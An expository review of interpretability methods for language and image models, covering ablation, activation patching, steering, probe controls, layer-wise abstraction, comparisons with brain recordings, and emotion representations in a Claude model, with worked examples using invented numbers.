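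Networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. Researchers can stop a network, damage any combination of its parts, and then restore them (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019, *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*).

Ablation removes a part and measures how much performance drops. To ablate a whole transformer layer, the experimenter can skip it, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged, or replace its output with the average over many prompts. To ablate one direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it:

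$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - (h_\ell \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one. A drop shows that the intact network depended on the part in some way. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because another part may supply the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects the ablation of a single direction as a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the ablation would at least show whether the property can still be read from what remains.

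Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter could run the good-news prompt ending in "cake", store the vector at "cake" after layer 3, and insert it at the same place in the bad-news run. If $y$ is the probability that the model continues with a cheerful word, the share of the effect that the patch transfers is

$$R = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{bad}}}{y_{\text{good}} - y_{\text{bad}}}$$

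Suppose $y$ is 0.8 after good news, 0.2 after bad news, and 0.65 in the patched run. Then $R$ is 0.75, so the vector carries enough information about the news to produce three quarters of the news's effect on $y$. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the information has affected the rest of the network.

$R$ has to be zero before the first layer, because the vectors at "cake" are identical in both runs. After the last layer, it has to be one, because the vector at the final position completely determines the next token. $R$ therefore rises from zero to one in any transformer whose output depends on the news, whether or not it has a border. The relevant measurement is how the rise is distributed over the layers in between.

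Steering adds a chosen vector during the run:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding the pleasantness direction makes continuations more cheerful, that direction at this layer can influence the output. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, because a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that no ordinary text would cause. Experimenters can compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length, and check that the text remains fluent. The layer where a probe detects a property best may also differ from the layer where steering works best.

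### A worked example

Suppose the experiment with cake and mould uses a four-layer network and many sentences for each combination of word and news. At each layer, the experimenter first computes a difference-of-means direction from separate sentences in which word and context agree, so that the direction can reflect both, and then scores each prompt along this direction.

The numbers below are invented. At layer 3, the average scores are 11 for a pleasant word after good news, 3 for a pleasant word after bad news, 5 for an unpleasant word after good news and 1 for an unpleasant word after bad news. Pleasant words therefore average 7 and unpleasant words 3. Half the difference is 2, so the word explains a variance of 2² = 4. Scores average 8 after good news and 2 after bad news. Half the difference is 3, so the news explains a variance of 3² = 9.

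The news also makes a larger difference after a pleasant word (8 points) than after an unpleasant one (4 points). A quarter of the gap between 8 and 4 is 1, so this interaction contributes $1^2 = 1$ to the variance. If scores within each combination of word and news have a variance of 6, because the sentences differ in other ways, the total variance is $4 + 9 + 1 + 6 = 20$. The word explains $4/20$, or 20%, and the news explains $9/20$, or 45%. The same calculation at every layer gives the following table.

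| Layer | Pleasant word, good news | Pleasant word, bad news | Unpleasant word, good news | Unpleasant word, bad news | Variance within combinations | Share for word | Share for news | Share for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 45% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5% | 80% | 0% |

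To analyse whole activation vectors instead of scores, the experimenter replaces the squares with squared lengths.

The shares alone can mislead. Suppose the word's half-difference stayed at 4 through all four layers, while the news's half-difference grew from 0 to 8 and the variance within combinations stayed at 4. The word's share would fall from 80% to 19%, even though the word still moved the score as far as before. This could easily happen in a residual stream, where layers add new information to the old. Experimenters should therefore report the differences as well as the shares.

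### Testing for a border

In this invented network, the news gradually replaces the word. The next table compares that pattern with two others, also invented and with the same total variance. Each entry gives the share of variance for the word, then for the news.

| Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 80%, 0% | 45%, 20% | 20%, 45% | 5%, 80% |
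| Border | 80%, 0% | 80%, 0% | 5%, 80% | 5%, 80% |
| Mixture | 45%, 45% | 45%, 45% | 45%, 45% | 45%, 45% |

To tell these apart statistically, the experimenter can subtract the word's half-difference from the news's half-difference at each layer. This "balance" is negative where the word has the larger effect and positive where the news does. Across the layers, it is −4, −1, 1, 3 under gradual change; −4, −4, 3, 3 under a border; and 0 at every layer under a mixture. Real activations often grow with depth, so the scores at each layer should first be divided by their standard deviation.

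The first test is whether the balance changes with depth. Suppose an experimenter has 20 independent sets of prompts, each with its own pair of words and pair of contexts, and compares the balance at the first and last layers within each set. If depth made no difference, the balance would be as likely to fall as to rise in each set, and a rise in at least 18 of the 20 would occur by chance about once in 5,000 experiments. Establishing a mixture would require clear effects of both word and news at every layer, and little uncertainty about the size of any change. Failing to find a change would not be enough.

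If the balance does change, the next test is how much of the change happens in one step. Under the border, the step from layer 2 to layer 3 accounts for all 7 points. Under gradual change, the largest step accounts for 3 of the 7, not far above the third that perfectly even steps would give. Four layers are too few for a convincing test. In a network with dozens of layers, the experimenter can fit an S-shaped curve to the balance $B$:

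$$B(\ell) = B_0 + \frac{B_1}{1 + e^{-(\ell - m)/w}}$$

Here $B_0$ is the starting level, $B_1$ the total change, $m$ the layer at the midpoint of the change and $w$ its width in layers. In an eighty-layer model, a width of one layer would suggest a border, and a width of twenty would suggest gradual change. Resampling the 20 sets with replacement and refitting the curve each time gives a range for $w$. Fitting each set separately would also reveal any sharp switches that occur at different layers in different sets.

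The number of observations is 20, one for each set of prompts, however many layers and tokens the experimenter measures. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so treating them as independent samples would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this kind of error in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal, and suspected it in another 36%. Running all 20 sets of prompts on one trained network also supports conclusions only about that network. A claim about networks in general would require testing several networks that were trained separately.

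### Controls for probes

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the network only to identify words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might have label 17 wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

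The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. With the linear probe, the second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity was probably easier to read at the first layer, which would help a probe with both tasks. This is a serious confound for anyone trying to separate stimulus-driven content from more abstract content.

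The way labels are shuffled has to suit the experiment's design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still score by recognizing the position. Subtracting its score from the real probe's score removes the credit for position. In the cake experiment, one could similarly shuffle the news labels separately within the "cake" prompts and the "mould" prompts. Uneven labels can also inflate a probe's score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* counts a probe as right if the correct answer is among its top ten guesses. On questions about the colours of objects, a probe could score about 88% just by learning which colours are common.

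An untrained network of the same design is another useful control. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before any training, random features alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. Attention in a transformer with random weights may likewise carry some trace of the news to the last word. The difference between the trained and untrained networks shows what training contributes. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) used this control in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, which compared image classifiers with a part of the human visual cortex. They found that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

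The experimenter can also train the same kind of probe on a separate text encoder or on counts of short word sequences. If these probes do as well as the original, the original may be picking up a regularity in the sentences. *False Sense of Security* (2025) raises this concern about probes for harmful requests. One probe on a version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 100% on prompts from the dataset used to train it, but only 16.5% on harmful prompts from another dataset.

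None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When similar networks started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

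To test whether a model uses a property, an experimenter has to change the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews two such experiments. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that had been easy to read did not always affect the model's predictions much. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural to adjust the activations, which improved the model's subject-verb agreement.

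### Controls for ablation

Damage to an early layer affects all the later ones, so a drop in accuracy on one task alone does not show that the layer is specific to that task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing layer 2 of a 24-layer model lowers its accuracy at recognizing dangerous doses from 90% to 50%, and its accuracy at grammar from 95% to 55%. Layer 2 may simply put the text into a form that everything else requires.

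The experimenter should therefore measure several abilities and remove other layers for comparison. If removing layer 18 lowered the score for dangerous doses to 55% but left grammar at 94%, the effect would be much more specific. Even then, the drop would show that the ability depends on layer 18, but not that it resides there, because the layer might only pass on a judgement that earlier layers had made or convert it into a form required for the output.

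Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can also subtract one layer's contribution just before the output, while keeping every other layer's contribution as it was in the intact run. The resulting drop in performance comes from losing that layer's direct contribution to the output. The difference between this drop and the one from ordinary ablation comes from the layer's effect on later layers. I expect most of the damage from ablating an early layer to be indirect.

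### Choosing layers after seeing the results

According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers typically choose a layer by a rule of thumb or by training a probe at every layer and taking the best. The second method favours layers that scored well by luck, which inflates the reported score. If 80 independent measurements were pure noise, the highest would still average about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Scores from different layers are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

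A brain-imaging experiment with a design much like the one here shows how badly this can mislead. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues analysed recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to choose responsive locations in one brain region, then trained a decoder on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The decoder identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

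When the researchers chose the locations with independent data, accuracy dropped to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the kind of judgement. The selection had therefore produced all of the apparent evidence about the task, but not all of the evidence about the stimulus. Experimenters studying networks can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another, or by reporting every layer. The same precautions apply when they choose the midpoint of a supposed border between layers.

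### Parallel streams within layers

A single score per layer can hide separate streams of information. Suppose one direction in a layer responds only to the word, with a half-difference of 6, and another responds only to the news, also with a half-difference of 6. Averaging the two directions gives a score of 3 for each factor, which is the mixture in the table above. A layer in which every direction responded to both factors could give the same score. Averaging over a band of layers, or over all the attention heads in one layer, also loses this distinction.

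Separate probes for the word and the news can help if the experimenter also checks how much each probe's score changes with the other factor. If the two probes find different directions, the next step is to ablate one and see what happens to the other. If removing the word direction left the news's effect on the output intact, the layer would contain two streams that can work independently.

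## What can be read from each layer

Many early comparisons between layers and stages of perception compared image classifiers with human vision. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) before they reach areas such as the ventral temporal cortex, whose activity distinguishes categories like animals and tools. Researchers found that early layers tended to match V1, while late layers matched the later areas. But shape and category often go together in ordinary photographs, so a layer that appears to represent snakes may only represent long, thin things.

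*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of pictures in which shape did not predict category. One set had 32 pictures of animals and other objects, half of them elongated and half rounded. The other had 54 pictures, one for each combination of six categories and nine shapes. People arranged the pictures by similarity in shape and, separately, in category. The researchers then compared these arrangements with the distances between activations in each layer of four classifiers, which ranged from 8 to 50 layers.

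In the first layer, shape was usually detectable and category was not. The correlation with category stayed near or below the threshold of statistical significance through most of each network, rose over the last few layers, and peaked at the last one. Shape was still present at the last layer, where correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.60 for shape and from 0.22 to 0.42 for category. Shape had the higher correlation in four of the eight combinations of network and picture set, so the last layers held a mixture of the two rather than category alone. Because an image classifier has to output a category, the late rise in category information could reflect the output task as much as abstraction.

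Zeman's group also compared the layers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. V1 best matched layer 3 in the 8-layer network, layer 13 in the 19-layer one, and layers 44 to 47 in the 50-layer one. The front of the ventral temporal cortex best matched the last layer in all four networks. The networks therefore shared the brain's order of processing, but the best match to V1 ranged from less than halfway to about nine tenths of the way through the network.

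Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, asked 16 people to arrange 92 pictures of objects by similarity, without telling them which properties to consider. In both classifiers tested, the last layer predicted the arrangements better than earlier layers did. But a simple model built from category labels that other people had given the pictures, such as "face" and "animal", predicted the arrangements better than any layer.

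Deep networks show some effects found in human perception but not others. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested 13 effects from psychology and neuroscience by restating each in terms of distances between activations. Six effects appeared in all five trained classifiers, one in a single classifier, and six in none. The missing effects included sensitivity to three-dimensional shape and to one object blocking another. Two of the six shared effects also appeared in a network with random weights, so they didn't require training.

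One of the shared effects was Weber's law, which says that how noticeable a change in length is depends on its proportion of the original length. Early layers tracked absolute differences in length, while later layers tracked relative ones. A law of perception therefore held in the later layers, which would count as cognitive under a simple division of the network. Other effects appeared in some layers and disappeared in later ones. For example, a face with its parts turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but normal when the whole face is inverted. In one 16-layer classifier, a corresponding difference appeared in some later layers but disappeared before the output. In a similar network trained to recognize faces, the difference persisted through the final layers. Whether a layer shows a perceptual effect can therefore depend on the network's task as well as on depth.

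Some comparisons with the brain concern only the amount of activity in each layer. *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Gain and Siegelmann, 2019) builds on a finding that abstract tasks produce more activity in brain regions far from the senses. Gain and Siegelmann measured whether more complex pictures produced more activity in a network's deeper layers, and the resulting score predicted how well networks performed on new pictures. But their measure of complexity was entropy, roughly how varied the values in a picture are. A picture of random noise can have high entropy without being abstract, and a layer's total activity does not show what the layer represents.

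Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They pointed out that most comparisons average over pictures that differ in many ways at once, so a high score does not identify the features behind the match. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though it works in an entirely different way. Bowers and colleagues called for experiments that change one property at a time to test a hypothesis. The experiments with pictures that separated shape from category partly do this, as do the tests of perceptual effects.

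Later work with language models strengthens the objection. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses layers of language models to predict activity in high-level visual areas, and the best predictions come from two models that process text. A layer can evidently match a visual area without processing any images, so matching one does not make the layer perceptual. Researchers have also begun to test why some layers predict the brain better than others, mostly by measuring intrinsic dimension.

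### A peak in the middle of language models

In image classifiers, category was clearest at the last layer. In language models, the middle layers seem to be richest in abstract content. Cheng and Antonello investigated why middle layers predict brain activity better than the last layer. Their brain data came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of English podcast stories during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The researchers ran a language model on each word with at least 256 tokens of context, then fitted a regression from one layer's activations to the signal at each point in the brain. A layer's score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals.

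In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) extended this work to six language models and three speech models. They also added electrocorticography (ECoG) recordings, taken with electrodes on the surface of the brain, from nine people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they again used 10,000 short passages of varied text for the language models, and they used 10,000 audiobook clips for the speech models.

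For each model, the table gives the correlation across layers between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well that layer predicts brain activity. OPT and Pythia are families of language models, and the last three rows are speech models. The two studies calculated the correlations somewhat differently.

| Model | fMRI, 2024 | fMRI, 2026 | ECoG, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
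| OPT-1.3b | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| OPT-13b | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-160m | – | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-410m | – | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| WavLM-base-plus | – | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| WavLM-large | – | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Whisper-large | – | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The layer with the highest dimension was usually the one that best predicted brain activity, or next to it. The largest gap was 5 layers, in the 40-layer OPT-13b. Across the pooled layers of all nine models, the correlation between dimension and how well a layer predicted brain activity was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG. The clearest exception was WavLM-base-plus, which predicted brain activity mainly through its resemblance to the auditory cortex, which processes basic properties of sound.

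These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because in most of the models both quantities rise towards the middle layers and then fall, and any two smooth curves of that shape will correlate strongly. Neighbouring layers are also not independent observations.

Evidence from training is more convincing. Cheng and colleagues measured Pythia-6.9b at eight points during training. The peak in dimension emerged gradually and changed position before settling at layer 13 of 32. The layer that best predicted brain activity settled at 13 for fMRI and 12 for ECoG. The network's architecture stayed the same throughout, so layer number alone cannot determine where the peak occurs.

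### Building meaning and predicting words

Both studies divide a language model's work into a phase that builds up the meaning of the text and a phase that predicts the next word. The main reason is that the model's layers predict the next word and brain activity best at different depths. Using the tuned lens, Cheng and colleagues found that next-token prediction improved steadily with depth and was always best at the last layer, while the layer that best predicted brain activity lay between 40% and 70% of the way through. If the match with the brain came from information about the next word, the last layer should have matched best.

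In a regression that included both intrinsic dimension and next-token error, a layer whose dimension was one standard deviation higher predicted fMRI responses 0.63 standard deviations better, while next-token error made no difference. For ECoG, the effect was 0.97 for dimension and 0.26 for next-token error.

In the language models, probes recovered properties related to meaning most easily near the peak in dimension, while surface properties of the text became harder to recover with depth. In the speech models, they recovered acoustic properties best in early layers and meaning best in later ones.

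One proposed explanation for this pattern is that two pressures compete. All layers of a model have the same design and learn from the same text with the same objective, so the differences between them must come from their position in the network. A middle layer can add information that many later layers will use. The last layers have to predict the next token, so they can discard distinctions that don't affect that prediction.

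In OPT-1.3b, which shifts sharply towards next-token prediction, layer 17 of 24 predicts brain activity best, and next-token error starts to fall steeply at the same layer. The layers before the peak in dimension also arrange texts quite differently from those after it. The shift is more gradual in Pythia, so a border between perception-like and cognition-like layers may exist in only some language models.

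This border would not separate perception from cognition. Much of the phase that builds meaning would already count as cognition by the current-token criterion, because the meaning of a passage comes largely from earlier words. The later phase is closer to the output but seems to contain less abstract information about the text, so layers do not simply become more cognitive with depth.

High dimension alone does not make a layer resemble the brain. Cheng and colleagues tested this by assigning each word a random vector and transforming these into feature sets of increasing dimension. The correlation with recorded fMRI signals levelled off at about 0.04, even when the intrinsic dimension exceeded 150. The best layers of trained models had fewer dimensions but correlations above 0.1. To resemble the brain, a layer needs useful features, and high dimension seems to be a side effect of having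 many of them.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned layer 9 of WavLM-base-plus to predict fMRI signals. This improved the layer's predictions and raised both its intrinsic dimension and the amount of meaning that probes could read from it. The experiment changed the match with the brain directly, as Bowers and colleagues had asked controlled experiments to do. But the researchers fine-tuned only this speech model, the one whose dimension had shown no clear relation to brain prediction, so the result does not establish that a language model would respond the same way.

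### Rules that carry over to new words

Other researchers have looked for abstraction by changing the vocabulary. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" have no words in common, but both follow the pattern ABBA. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave models two complete examples of such a pattern and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe to identify which of six patterns a prompt followed, using prompts built from one set of words, and then tested it on prompts built from another set. Their main model was Qwen3-8B-Base, and they report broadly the same results for two other sizes of Qwen3 and for Llama and Gemma models.

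The probe was most accurate in the middle layers. At a similar depth, another probe became worse at identifying the last word the model had received. This looks like a move from stimulus-driven to abstract content. But Zhang and colleagues trained these probes on what each layer adds,

$$\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$. If the word is hard to read from $\Delta_\ell$, the layer adds little information about it, but the word may still be easy to read from the stream as a whole. The result therefore shows a change in what the layers contribute, and the activations themselves could still hold both kinds of content.

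The choice of patterns also makes a high score easier to reach than it may seem. The six patterns form three pairs, and the patterns in each pair share their first three letters, as ABBA and ABBB do. A probe that recognized only the arrangement of the three words in the unfinished example would be right half the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. To do better, it would need information from the complete examples, the same information that determines the next word. A full representation of the pattern would therefore be both abstract and output-directed.

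The study also scored attention heads by how their activity changed while a model solved ten maths word problems. The researchers recorded the size of each head's output at every token, then estimated how much the activity of each pair of heads revealed about that pair's activity at the next token. Some of this information was available only from the two heads together, and some from either head alone. Heads with relatively more of the first kind counted as combining information, and heads with more of the second kind as preserving it. The combining heads were most common in the middle layers, and the preserving ones in the outer layers.

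These scores depend on which components are included. For the feed-forward blocks alone, the transition across layers was gradual, but adding attention produced a more distinct middle region. This region began earlier in the smallest Qwen3 model than in the main model, and it was broader in the largest. The method also reduces each head's output to a single number per token, so it can detect that two heads vary together in a certain way, but not what information they combine.

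Zhang and colleagues then intervened. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the change in what each later layer added:

$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \tilde{\Delta}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert}$$

Here $s$ is the skipped layer and $\tilde{\Delta}_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds when $s$ is skipped. If $D$ is 0.5, the change is half as large as the later layer's usual contribution. In other versions, they skipped the layer only while the model processed the prompt, or subtracted the layer's contribution from the input to a single later layer. In all of these versions, the largest changes tended to come from middle layers, so later layers depend on what the middle ones write.

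In a further experiment, the researchers removed more and more attention heads from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and measured its accuracy on maths word problems. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and most slowly when they removed the preserving heads first. This is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter for these problems. The experiment had no control task, such as judging grammar, so it does not show that the heads are specific to abstract reasoning. Removing whole heads and layers also does not show whether the model was using the patterns that the probes found.

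### High and low dimension

The two lines of research seem to conflict on the middle layers. Cheng's group found that intrinsic dimension peaks there, while Zhang and colleagues found that dimension falls. Both groups interpreted their result as a sign of abstraction.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found that intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model they tested on Wikipedia passages, including a Qwen model. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rise and fall in six models from three families. The estimates for each of the six peaked at about 19 to 22 dimensions, although the activation vectors contained between 768 and 2,048 numbers.

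The estimation method doesn't seem to explain it either. Zhang and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood estimator, which compares the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a peak in the middle layers with the same type of estimator on inputs from sets of language tasks.

The inputs are a more likely explanation. Cheng's group used 10,000 unrelated passages. Zhang and colleagues used 50 maths word problems and took activations from at most 30 generated tokens per problem, or at most 1,500 points in total. Intrinsic dimension depends on how the inputs differ from one another, and maths problems differ in fewer ways than text in general.

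In a hypothetical example, an early layer represents 20 properties of wording and a middle layer represents 40 properties of meaning. Varied text might differ in all of them, so the dimension would rise from 20 to 40 between the two layers. Maths problems might differ in 15 properties of wording but only 8 of meaning, because they all involve finding a quantity. The dimension would fall from 15 to 8, even though neither layer had changed.

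The way Zhang and colleagues sampled tokens could add to the effect. Their estimator used each point's 20 nearest neighbours. If a middle layer represents the problem similarly from one token to the next, many of those neighbours will come from the same solution. The estimate would then partly describe the path of a single solution, which may have few dimensions. Early layers depend more on the current token, so this would affect them less.

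The results are therefore compatible, and the two groups broadly agree that middle layers hold abstract content. To test the explanation, a researcher could run the maths problems and the varied passages through one model, take one token from each text, and use the same estimator for both. Dimension alone cannot serve as a measure of abstraction, because the same layer could have a high or a low dimension depending on the inputs.

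The curves also do not always rise and fall just once. Baroni and colleagues found a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models. In the work on visual areas, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* places the best layer of Qwen3 immediately after its last high-dimensional phase, not at a peak. Two phases are a useful first description of a language model, but describing some models seems to require more.

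### A "Perception Layer" that is not a depth

The "Perception Layer" in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* is a level in a taxonomy, not a depth in the network. The researchers listed 45 capabilities from thousands of papers about language models and assigned each to one of four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application), partly by following Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of cognitive complexity used in education.

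The researchers used features to link these capabilities to a model's internals. They got the features for each layer from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of thousands. They then grouped features that responded to similar inputs into "parcels", producing 270 in their main model, Gemma2-2B. Their method slightly favours grouping features from nearby layers, but a parcel can still span many layers. For example, one parcel that responds to contradictions includes features from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

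The tests of the four levels do not concern depth either. In one, the researchers compared written descriptions of the parcels with descriptions of the levels, and most parcels fitted their own level best. In another, they trained small models from scratch and found that practice in looking up single facts helped the models answer questions that required combining two. This supports the idea that some capabilities build on others, but it gives no reason to expect perception in the first quarter of the layers, since a model could carry out both steps in the same layers at different tokens. To find out where the levels lie, researchers would need to compare the depths of the features assigned to each.

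### Use and goals

The regression that predicts brain activity is a kind of probe, so it has the same limitation as other probes. In the Tylenol example, the danger of the dose might be readable in a middle layer that has high dimension and closely matches the brain, yet have no effect on the reply.

Goals are harder to find by reading activations, because many experiments keep them constant. The people in the fMRI studies only had to listen to stories, so their brain activity showed little about how goals differ. In the maths experiments, the goal was always to answer correctly. A constant goal adds nothing to the variation that intrinsic dimension measures, and a probe cannot learn to recognize a goal without examples in which it is absent. Both methods could therefore miss a constant goal even if it affected every layer.

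NeuroCogMap's parcels predicted people's brain activity during a decision task with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.344 for the best conventional language representation. This gain is small and comes from ten participants. Because the parcels span layers, they also could not show at which depth a goal is represented. The participants' brain activity also reflected the task's pictures, rules and outcomes, so to isolate the goal, an experimenter has to change it while keeping everything else the same.

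## Changing the context while keeping the words the same

If two prompts differ in one word and then continue with identical sentences, any difference in a model's activations during those sentences must come from the context. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, represents emotions at different depths. They call the representations in its early-middle layers "sensory" and those in its middle-late layers "action". Their experiments resemble the invented cake and mould experiment, but they mostly vary the context while keeping the words that follow the same.

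### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. One story for "desperate" describes a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested.

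They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, averaging over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion $e$ at layer $\ell$ is a difference of means:

$$v_{e,\ell} = \bar{h}_{e,\ell} - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e',\ell}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{e,\ell}$ is the average activation over the 1,200 stories for that emotion, and the sum runs over all 171 emotions. To reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model. They took the directions along which the resulting activations varied most, enough to cover half the variance, and removed them from every vector. A new activation's score for "happy" is how far it lies along the "happy" vector.

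On other documents, each vector scored high on passages that fitted its emotion. Shared vocabulary weakens this as evidence of abstraction, because stories about desperation use similar words even without the word "desperate". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this by averaging static word vectors, which are the same in every context. These averages were enough to decode emotions, including on new topics. Removing every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the decoding score by only about one point.

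Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word vectors to show a similar structure, and they treat the arrangement of the emotions as a sanity check. The objection that the vectors may only reflect vocabulary matters most for the earliest layers. Activations in those layers mostly reflect the current token, so an early vector is close to an average of the words in the stories and should respond to emotional words. Testing whether any layer represents more than vocabulary requires prompts in which the words barely change.

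### The marriage and the party

In one pair of prompts, a user says they have been married for 10 years. Things have been "really hard" lately in one prompt and "really good" in the other. Both continue with the same sentence, which begins "We're throwing a big anniversary party" and mentions close friends and live music. The user then asks what to do.

At the word "hard" or "good", the early layers showed the largest difference in the "happy" score. During the sentence about the party, the early layers showed almost no difference, but the late layers still showed one. The late-layer difference peaked at "throwing", stayed small through the rest of the sentence, and became large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

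The difference at "throwing" has to begin at zero, as it did at "cake" in the invented experiment, because both versions start with the same vector at that word. But attention could have brought in the context in the first layer, so the small difference in the early layers reflects what the model learned.

A model could produce this pattern without much understanding. If attention copied some of the positive tone of "good" to later words, the party would look happier without the model representing anything about the marriage.

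### The dose of Tylenol

The second pair is a version of the cheerful message about an overdose of Tylenol. The user feels "really great", has just taken either 1000mg or 8000mg of Tylenol, reports that all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The two messages differ only in the first digit of the dose.

At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers the difference grew, with a higher "terrified" score for the dangerous dose. This score was already higher during the user's message, even though the user sounds delighted, and the gap was largest just before the reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a related test in which the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as a claimed dose became more dangerous.

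Copying a mood from an earlier word cannot explain this result, because neither digit has much of a mood. The model has to recognize that the dose is dangerous, and it can only do this at later tokens, after it has received "mg of Tylenol". A large difference at the digit itself, at any depth, would therefore have some other cause.

Large numbers might still raise the "terrified" score in general. A message about 1000mg or 8000mg of sugar would be a useful control, since 8000mg is only about two teaspoons. If the late layers responded to the dose of the drug but not to the amount of sugar, the number alone could not explain the response.

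### Negation and the friend who returns

The researchers also compared users who said they were feeling a particular emotion with users who said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar positive scores in both cases. By the late layers, the score had dropped to near zero when the emotion was negated but stayed strongly positive when it was affirmed.

The depth at which this change appeared depended on the position in the prompt. The two cases differed even in the early layers at "now", the last word of the user's statement, but only in later layers at the colon before the reply. This makes it difficult to assign negation to a particular layer.

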